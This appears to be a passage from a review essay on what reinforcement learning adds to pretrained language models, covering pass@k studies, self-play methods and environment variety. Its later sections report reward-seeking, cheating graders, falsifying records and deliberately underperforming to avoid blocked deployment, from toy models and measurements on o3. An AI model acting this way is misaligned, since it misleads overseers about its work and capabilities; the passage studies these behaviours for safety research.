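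Program code largely removes this restriction, because a general programming language can express any environment that a computer can run. The environments an agent trains in then depend on which programs the generator writes and which the system keeps. POET and XLand keep only tasks on which an agent already has some success, which saves computation but excludes any task that requires a completely new skill from the start. Stooke and colleagues also name the agent's network as a limit on what their training process can achieve.

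The reward has to change as well as the world. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go, will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Their own system falls short of this standard because it changes the terrain but always rewards the walkers only for crossing it.

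## Language models: what pretraining, self-play and task environments each contribute

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned nearly everything in their training environment. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing. By the time reinforcement learning starts, it can usually do algebra, write programs and explain the rules of Go.

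Taken literally, the upper-limit claim therefore fails for language models. A model that trains on tic-tac-toe still knows algebra afterwards, and is far more complex than the game. In the inequality for description length, the starting data d is now by far the largest term. A more useful question is how much reinforcement learning adds to what pretraining supplied. If w₀ stands for the pretrained weights, the same proof gives

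K(w | w₀) ≤ K(e) + K(a) + K(s) + c.

The left side is the length of the shortest program that turns the pretrained weights into the final ones. The environment e now includes the training problems and the program that checks the answers. As before, the limit does not account for computing time, so a long training run on simple tasks could still add the kind of skill that epiplexity is meant to measure. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how often this happens in practice.

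### New abilities or more reliable ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. Models trained this way score much higher on tests of mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn to solve problems that were beyond them or become more consistent at problems they could already solve occasionally.

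To tell these apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost always solves both, since its chance of solving the second at least once is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%. The trained model still solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

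Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

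With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 of these hardest problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

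Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". This is the upper-limit claim with the pretrained model in place of the environment. They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, could exceed this limit. A distilled model did better than its starting model at every value of k.

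However, the limit can't be absolute. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, any such model would solve every problem, so "solvable" has to mean solvable within some number of attempts. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two, most people would call that a new ability.

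### Longer training

ProRL, an Nvidia project also from 2025, came to the opposite conclusion. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. It reported that the trained model always succeeded on some tasks where the starting model never had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar result on artificial families of programming problems that the starting model failed however often it tried. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

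Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Some apparent new abilities turned out to be gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore holds for only a small part of what the model can do.

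Training for longer also brought diminishing returns. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem raised its mathematics score from 61.7% to 62.1%, after which the score fell slightly. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.9%. As with the larger batches in hide-and-seek, more attempts make a rare success more likely to appear and affect the weights, although the improvement here was small.

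### Why gains can be hard to see

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training makes such losses likely. The model typically attempts each training problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, which gives an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its estimated pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that rare solutions to other problems disappear. On two difficult tests, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

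Chen and colleagues found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so the problem might appear to become solvable or unsolvable even if the model hasn't changed.

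In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. The model can learn from these failures because each wrong answer receives a reward of −1, which shifts probability from that answer to others. The usual algorithm, GRPO, can't learn from such problems because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and if all eight rewards are zero, so are all the differences.

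Chen and colleagues used this result to develop a method that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems. On three larger tests, the change was less than half a percentage point. The method mostly prevents the usual losses, and there is weaker evidence that it extends what the model can do.

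Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a larger gain by adding worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve and trained it on the teacher's solutions. They then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The models can't have learned much mathematics from so few examples, but they may have picked up approaches they would otherwise hardly ever have tried. Like the distillation result, this suggests that training on a little new text can increase the range of problems a model can solve, which training on reward alone usually doesn't do.

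### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The two sides' measurements now seem to conflict less than their conclusions do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 review, calls the debate unresolved but describes a partial consensus that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

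Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for this. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Training on the rare digits at first widened the range of images the network could classify, but the network then began to forget the common digits. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage this way.

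They found a similar trade-off in a language model with three billion parameters. Training it only on hard mathematics problems steadily increased the share of previously unsolved test problems that it solved, but lowered its accuracy on easier ones. Models start out strong in mathematics, so they have a lot to forget, and the losses can outweigh the gains. The gains are easier to see on unfamiliar puzzles, where models have little ability to lose. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found a narrowing and ProRL found an expansion.

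Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than you would expect from its scores. They could predict the behaviour of four models trained this way quite accurately by treating the change in weights as a linear correction to the starting model. The same approximation failed badly for two models trained to imitate written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

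A small change can still have large effects when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed on about 35% of attempts, although none of the steps is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. Someone who defines ability by the individual steps would call the same result an improvement in reliability.

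Tool-use tasks may offer more room for such combinations, as Yue and colleagues had suggested. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On 100 of these questions, with 64 attempts at each, the trained model solved five that the starting model had failed, and failed one that the starting model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so the result is only suggestive. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the model making better use of strategies it already had.

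The models in these studies have between one and 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that their findings may not carry over to larger ones. For models of this size, the evidence favours a weaker claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. Reinforcement learning can extend what a pretrained model can do, but the usual methods mostly make its existing abilities more reliable, and the model often loses some of them.

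### Self-play with and without documents

The teacher's solutions came from outside the training process. Self-play might make such help unnecessary, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. In one version for language models, the model writes its own problems and then solves them. R-Zero does this without any outside material. It has no answer key, so it treats the model's most common answer as correct. Absolute Zero uses only programming tasks, where it can find the right answer by running the code.

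*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared these closed methods with an open one, in which a single network plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The Reasoner must then answer it without seeing the passage.

The Reasoner makes eight attempts and earns a point for each correct answer. The Challenger's reward depends on the variance of the results, v = p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers:

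reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

If four answers are correct, v is 0.25 and the Challenger's reward is 1, the maximum. The reward is about 0.37 if only one answer is correct, and about 0.04 if all or none are. A badly formed question brings a penalty of 0.1. The Challenger therefore does best with questions that the Reasoner gets right half the time, which keeps the difficulty matched to the Reasoner's ability.

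One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and explained that they must look equally large from Earth for a solar eclipse. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, it made up a planet with a moon at a different distance and asked how far away the planet's star would have to be for an eclipse.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, the average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning were:

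| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 35.8% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% |
| Questions from a larger model that doesn't learn | 43.0% |
| SPICE | 44.9% |

SPICE also had the highest average with three other starting models. Both roles improved during training. When an early Reasoner answered questions from progressively later Challengers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When later Reasoners answered questions from an early Challenger, their success rate rose from 55% to 85%.

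In a separate comparison, SPICE improved the starting model from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them. It therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without documents.

### Why the documents helped

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why closed self-play stalls. First, errors build up when a model trains on unchecked answers. They cite R-Zero's own answer key, which fell from 79% to 63% accuracy. Second, both roles share the same knowledge, so the Challenger can't set a real challenge. KataGo had a similar problem when it played against copies of itself. Liu and colleagues also list Language Self-Play, which trains without outside data, among the methods that stall, but they did not include it in their comparison.

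A simpler explanation, supported by results with different collections of documents, is that the documents contained material relevant to the tests. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4% on the mathematics tests and 29.8% on the general ones. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. In both cases the Challenger had information that the Reasoner lacked, so that difference can't explain why each collection helped most with its own subject.

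The Reasoner also had some indirect access to the documents. It shares its weights with the Challenger, and those weights change as the Challenger learns to write questions about the passages. Even with separate weights, a question can contain facts from the passages, and the reward indicates which answers are right.

The choice of task difficulty also mattered, about as much as the documents did. When the researchers kept the documents but rewarded the Challenger just for the Reasoner's failures, as Absolute Zero does, the score was only 40.7%.

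One could separate the two explanations by training a model on the same passages with ordinary next-word prediction, then having it play both roles without documents. None of the compared methods does this. The results show that outside text helps, but not that closed self-play stalls because the two roles know the same things. In Go, where the rules decide who has won, two players with identical knowledge can teach each other a great deal. R-Zero has no such independent check, which may limit it more than the roles' shared knowledge does.

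### Simple games and reasoning tests

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models without documents, by having them play three simple games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation game. The only reward was for winning. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base had improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although it had practised none of the subjects. Training on poker alone raised its score to 43.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SPICE, because the sets of tests differ.

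One network played both sides, which made training unstable at first. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage, so its wins are weaker evidence of good moves than the second player's wins. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and did worse on the tests.

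Several comparisons help show what self-play contributed. A model that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%, so seeing good play helped, but less than self-play. Performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but progress stopped once the agent found ways to exploit it. Its win rate against one such opponent rose from 0 to 62.5%, whereas a self-playing model won about half its games against a recent version of itself throughout training. As in the boxing experiments, training was more useful when the opponent was also learning.

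Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. They had another language model label the reasoning in games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Some habits therefore appear in both games and mathematics, but these figures can't show that the models learned them from the games.

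Other results suggest that self-play mainly brought out abilities the models already had. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a fixed opponent, fewer than the 24.5% won by a random player. The model can discuss mathematics, so it presumably had some idea of how to play and probably struggled with following instructions. A model that had learned to follow instructions but had not trained on the three self-play games averaged 57.6% over six games, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on all three. On the reasoning tests, two Qwen models without such preparation gained about ten percentage points from self-play. A Llama model that already followed instructions gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4.

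Learning to format answers correctly could also account for part of the gain. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found that starting models scored higher when the checker was less strict about where the answer appeared. This can't be the whole explanation for SPIRAL, because the models trained on recorded games or against fixed opponents could have learned the same thing, yet they improved less. The published averages mostly reflect how often a single attempt succeeds. Comparing pass@256 before and after self-play would show whether the games enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

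SPIRAL is good evidence against a simple form of the claim that complex behaviour requires a complex environment. A four-billion-parameter model became noticeably better at difficult mathematics by playing games as simple as tic-tac-toe. But the model had learned its mathematics in pretraining, and these games would probably not help a network with random weights in the same way.

### More tasks or more environments

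If tic-tac-toe can improve a model's mathematics, a wide range of environments might do more. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways to increase that range. Researchers can add situations within one type of environment, such as more websites for an agent to browse. They can also add environments that differ in their rules, observations and rewards, such as the online shop, search tool, simulated household, grid world and Minecraft-based crafting game used in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026).

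*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training prepares agents for unfamiliar worlds only if the rules of the environment change. Adding more tasks under one set of rules makes an agent better under those rules but doesn't teach it to adapt. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with AdA, which learned to adapt to rules that varied between tasks.

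*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as another source of variety. Training often keeps the harness the same even when the tasks and environments vary. An agent might then come to depend on one way of calling a tool or receiving its results, and do worse with another.

SPIRAL gives some idea of how much variety in training games helps. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% of its games on average, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on only one. However, three of the six test games were the training games, which favours the model that had practised all of them. On the three games that no model had practised, the multi-game model averaged 71.8% and the single-game models averaged between 68.5% and 69.4%, so variety helped with unfamiliar games by only about two to three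 percentage points. Three training games are too few to show what hundreds of environments would do.

Transfer to a different kind of task is less certain. Zhai and colleagues' search agent, which had practised combining search results, also took a mathematics test without its search tool. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 84 of 100 problems, the same number as before training. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) uses a single, very flexible environment instead of many narrow ones. The model is given general tasks inside a working computer and has to explore to find what it needs. The paper reports that this improves generalisation without data made specially for training agents.

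What a model gains from a new environment also depends on what it learned before. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial reasoning problems, which let the researchers control everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. Adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation. Similarly, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the starting model already gives reasonable probability to the right kind of answer.

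For a language model, the requirement claim therefore has to cover pretraining as well as the environment. A model with the right background can gain a lot from a simple game. Without that background, it may never earn a first reward, and so gain nothing even from a rich world. Because every one of these environments has a grader, training in a greater variety of them might also unintentionally teach a model reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward instead of doing the task as intended.

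## Predicting the behaviour of more capable agents from how they are trained

Designers cannot rely on simple training environments to prevent surprises, because a simple environment may still produce a complex agent, and even a simple agent may behave unpredictably.

The first step is the claim that an agent's complexity is limited by its environment. This can be proved for description length if the limit also counts the learning algorithm, the random seed and the starting data, and ignores computing time. For a language model, the starting data alone make the agent complex, however simple the training task is.

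The second step is mistaken because behaviour with a short description can still be hard to forecast. The cellular automaton rule 30 has a very short description, yet the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on it made no progress in predicting it. Conversely, a complex agent can be predictable in the respect that matters. For example, we know that a perfect Connect Four player that moves first will always win, even if we can't predict any of its moves.

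A simple training environment can make an agent harder to predict, because policies that would behave differently elsewhere may behave identically in it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and during training both rules led to the same behaviour and the same reward. Placing the coin at random would have made the environment only slightly more complex, but running right would then have failed.

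It can be easier to predict what kinds of behaviour training will reinforce than which strategies agents will find. From the rules of hide-and-seek, anyone could have worked out that hiders gain by blocking the seekers' view. It was much harder to predict the agents' specific strategies, and box surfing surprised the people who had built the game. The rules also give no indication that box surfing would take about 380 million episodes to appear.

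### A toy model of reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a useful test case for language models because it scores well in almost any environment with a grader, provided the model can infer what the grader rewards. It isn't inevitable, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation, much like the Connect Four table, and never think about reward. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, uses a small mathematical model to work out when reasoning about reward should spread.

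The toy model sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share that do, R their average reward, and L the average reward of the other attempts. The post calls L the local skill, because it comes from habits that suit one environment and may be useless in the next. The expected reward is

J = pR + (1 − p)L,

and R − L is the skill gap.

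Training changes all three quantities. To keep them between 0 and 1, the toy model writes p = σ(z), R = σ(x) and L = σ(y), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If training moves z, x and y in whatever direction increases J, they change in a single environment at the rates

dz/dt = a p(1 − p)(R − L),

dx/dt = b p R(1 − R),

dy/dt = c (1 − p) L(1 − L).

The constants a, b and c are learning speeds. In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it gets more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves only with use, so a model that rarely reasons about reward improves at it slowly. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either because it starts with an advantage that ordinary practice doesn't close in time, or because it starts level and improves faster.

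When a model trains in several environments, what it learns in one also affects its behaviour in the others. Suppose there are N similar environments, and a fraction k of each change carries over to each of the others. The learning speed a then becomes a[1 + (N − 1)k], and b and c grow in the same way with their own values of k. Reasoning about reward might transfer well, since these tasks all have a grader, whereas knowing the quirks of one programming library helps with few other tasks.

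### One environment and two hundred

Suppose all the learning speeds are 1 and a model reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts, initially 1%. Those attempts earn 0.8 on average, and the rest earn 0.5. While p is small, the first equation means that 1/p falls at a rate equal to the skill gap. It starts at 100 and must fall to 2 before half of the attempts involve reasoning about reward.

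In a single environment, nearly all the practice goes into the local skill, which climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 in about 6.5 units of time. By then, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.01%. From that point on, ordinary attempts earn more reward, and p starts to decline.

Suppose there are 200 environments, and that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers completely between them while local skill doesn't transfer at all. Local skill in each environment improves as slowly as before, but 1/p falls 200 times as fast. Before local skill could catch up, 1/p would fall by about 166, which is more than enough for reasoning about reward to take over. This calculation holds R at 0.8, and letting R improve with practice would only help reward-seeking.

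With these numbers, the outcome changes at about 120 environments. If the model initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, the change would come at about 1,200. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it takes for the habit to prevail. According to the post, this relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

If local skill also carried over completely, it would climb 200 times as fast too, and p would again peak at about 1%. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking only if the model's ordinary skills are more specific to their environments than its reasoning about reward is. This may well be false for skills such as careful arithmetic.

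The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in starting skill, learning speed and similarity to one another. Greater variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it treats the effects of transfer as additive. It also assumes that a model can eventually reach a perfect score with or without reasoning about reward, and that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other. But a model that reasons about how its code will be graded still has to write working code. *Physics of RL* notes that if skill gained without reasoning about reward also improved the reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking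 would outcompete the other approach more easily.

Readers raised further objections in the comments on *Physics of RL*. One wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking is a much easier way to reach the same performance across many tasks, it should win out however rare it is at first. But if it mostly depends on local skill anyway, there is no reason for an agent to learn both. Including the difficulty of learning could therefore raise or lower the predicted amount of reward-seeking.

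The same reader pointed out that wide transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other useful abilities. Arithmetic also transfers well, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The post's author agreed, and thought that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want would fit the description too. So the equations describe any habit that helps in many settings, desirable or not. They would be the same for a habit of checking one's work as for a habit of reasoning about reward.

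Another reader described an agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might take control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise, or offer helpful encouragement. The reader argued that the post conflates two questions, whether an agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. The author replied that even the helpful agent could be a reward-seeker, because reward-seeking concerns the reasoning behind an action. So predicting that a model will seek reward isn't enough to predict whether it will behave badly.

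The toy model also does not show whether greater capability strengthens the pressure. A more capable model is better at guessing what a grader wants, which raises R, but it is also better at the tasks, which raises L.

The author thinks testing the assumptions on existing training runs is hopeless because too many things change at once. The author instead proposes small experiments in which researchers give a model a known skill gap and a known tendency to reason about reward. They could then train it on one environment, measure how much of what it learns carries over to others, and see whether adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a weaker initial tendency.

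### Measuring the pressure

Apart from the learning speed, the right-hand side of the toy model's first equation is a covariance. It measures how much reasoning about reward and the reward earned vary together across the model's attempts. Suppose 20% of attempts show a trait and earn 0.9 on average, while the rest earn 0.6. The pressure in favour of the trait is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048. If all attempts show the trait, or none do, the pressure is zero because there is no difference in reward between attempts with and without it to measure.

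Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that most of the debate so far rests on qualitative arguments, which measurements would make it possible to compare and test. They report that the framework held up in experiments with several training pipelines and models of different sizes.

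The framework predicts that spreading the same computing budget over a wider range of environments should favour traits that increase reward in many of them, such as reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model, but the agreement is not independent, because van der Weij gave feedback on drafts of *Physics of RL*.

In the example above, 200 environments also meant 200 times as much training. If total training is fixed instead, each environment gets only 1/200 of it, so local skill stays low for a long time while every step still strengthens the habit of reasoning about reward. But the skill gap can't exceed its starting value of 0.3 as long as R stays at 0.8, so 1/p falls by at most 0.3 per unit of training. Raising reward-seeking from 1% to half of all attempts would then take more than 300 units, however varied the tasks. A short training run might therefore show no increase in reward-seeking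 even if training favours it.

### Strategies that earn the same reward

Knowing the pressure is not enough to predict the strategy when several strategies satisfy it equally well. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied this with another toy model, in which an agent chooses among a few strategies and each has a score that determines its probability. Training changes the score of strategy i by an amount proportional to

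π(i) (r(i) − r̄),

where π(i) is how often the agent uses the strategy, r(i) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward over all strategies.

If two strategies earn the same reward, training reinforces the one the agent uses more often by a larger amount, so the ratio between the two keeps growing. If they start out equally common, whichever one comes up more often by chance in the first few attempts gets ahead and tends to stay ahead, especially with small batches and large update steps. Agents trained in identical environments can therefore develop different habits.

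Training can also favour a lower-reward strategy for a while. In one of Geodesic's examples, an agent can do its tasks honestly, which earns 0.8 on average because it completes only 80% of them, or cheat, which always earns 1. If it starts with 10% honest attempts, 5% cheating and 85% failures that earn nothing, the average reward is 0.13. The score for honesty then rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.13), or 0.067, while the score for cheating rises by only 0.05 × (1 − 0.13), or about 0.044. Later, when 95% of attempts are honest and 5% are cheating, the average is 0.81, so the score for honesty falls slightly and the score for cheating rises.

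With enough training, cheating always becomes the dominant behaviour in this model because it earns the highest reward. The rewards alone are enough to predict that outcome, but not when it will happen. Someone who tested the agent halfway through training would find it almost entirely honest and might wrongly expect it to stay that way.

Geodesic also applied the equation to motives, using an agent with an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking. The two succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two were indistinguishable in training, but only the run that started with more aligned thinking also behaved well in new situations. For language models, the starting mixture comes from pretraining and any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so knowing the environment may not be enough to predict the result.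 Geodesic presents these models as illustrations, not proof that language models behave the same way, and they cover only one task at a time.

Some evidence of such divergence comes from a small language model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts, which were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. All the runs with the same follow-up question saw the prompts in the same order, yet some models claimed human-like feelings, others announced a love of the universe, and one gave itself the highest reward for a "complete and well-structured draft". Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. A model that sets its own reward also has far more freedom than one trained with a fixed grader, so the results of ordinary training should vary less.

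Training might also favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of simple motives that would all lead to the behaviour that training reinforces most. It gives reward-seeking no special status among them, and presents it as far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

### Reward-seeking during one training run of o3

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking at several stages of a training run for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Some models write such reasoning out, but a model can also act on a belief without mentioning it.

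The obvious test is to tell a model what its grader prefers and see whether it complies. In one example, the researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and an apparently stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training:

1. They wrote documents in the style of news articles, academic papers and textbooks. According to these, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority wants ordinary loops.
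2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used a comprehension.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's to get the grader gap.

Written out, with G for the grader's preference and D for the other authority's,

grader gap = rate(G: comprehensions, D: loops) − rate(G: loops, D: comprehensions).

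If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Reading about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but both copies read about them, so that alone would not explain a gap between them. A model might also assume that users want whatever graders reward, so the documents make the two conflict.

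The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. During training, the grader gap tended to grow against all of them. When two of the other authorities conflicted in the documents, the gap between them stayed fairly flat and close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents more thoroughly, which could have enlarged an existing preference for the grader.

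The researchers repeated the test with honesty in place of programming style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish without the tool. An early version of o3 behaved much the same whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing at any cost, but a late version's behaviour depended heavily on which grader they described. A second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory records, gave the same result.

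Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its graders. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had acquired a weaker tendency to cheat, and its gap changed far less. Højmark's team also trained three models, each to please a different authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short programming tasks the measure identified the right one each time. Since even an ordinary model had a gap of 33 points, we can learn little from a single gap and more from how it changes during training.

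This is the best direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety. The researchers compared stages of one run, so they can't separate the effect of varied tasks from that of longer training. Extrapolating from this trend, Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as laboratories do more reinforcement learning.

### From reasoning about graders to behaviour

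*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examines the same part of o3's training and shows that a model's reasoning can change without a similar change in its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked how often the model reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario it had been given, which they call metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on any alignment environments. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests. It increased even where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it wrote more.

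In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that affects its future powers, and must then give a copy to a safety board. During training, the model considered a widening range of ideas about what might earn a reward. Its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell but ended close to where it began. Correctly predicting the growth in this metagaming would have been almost no help in predicting how the model would act.

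The training that OpenAI added before release had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learns that scoring too well on a quiz will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions (deliberately doing badly on the quiz) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large improvement in the first test is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or only to stop writing its reasoning down. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish the two.

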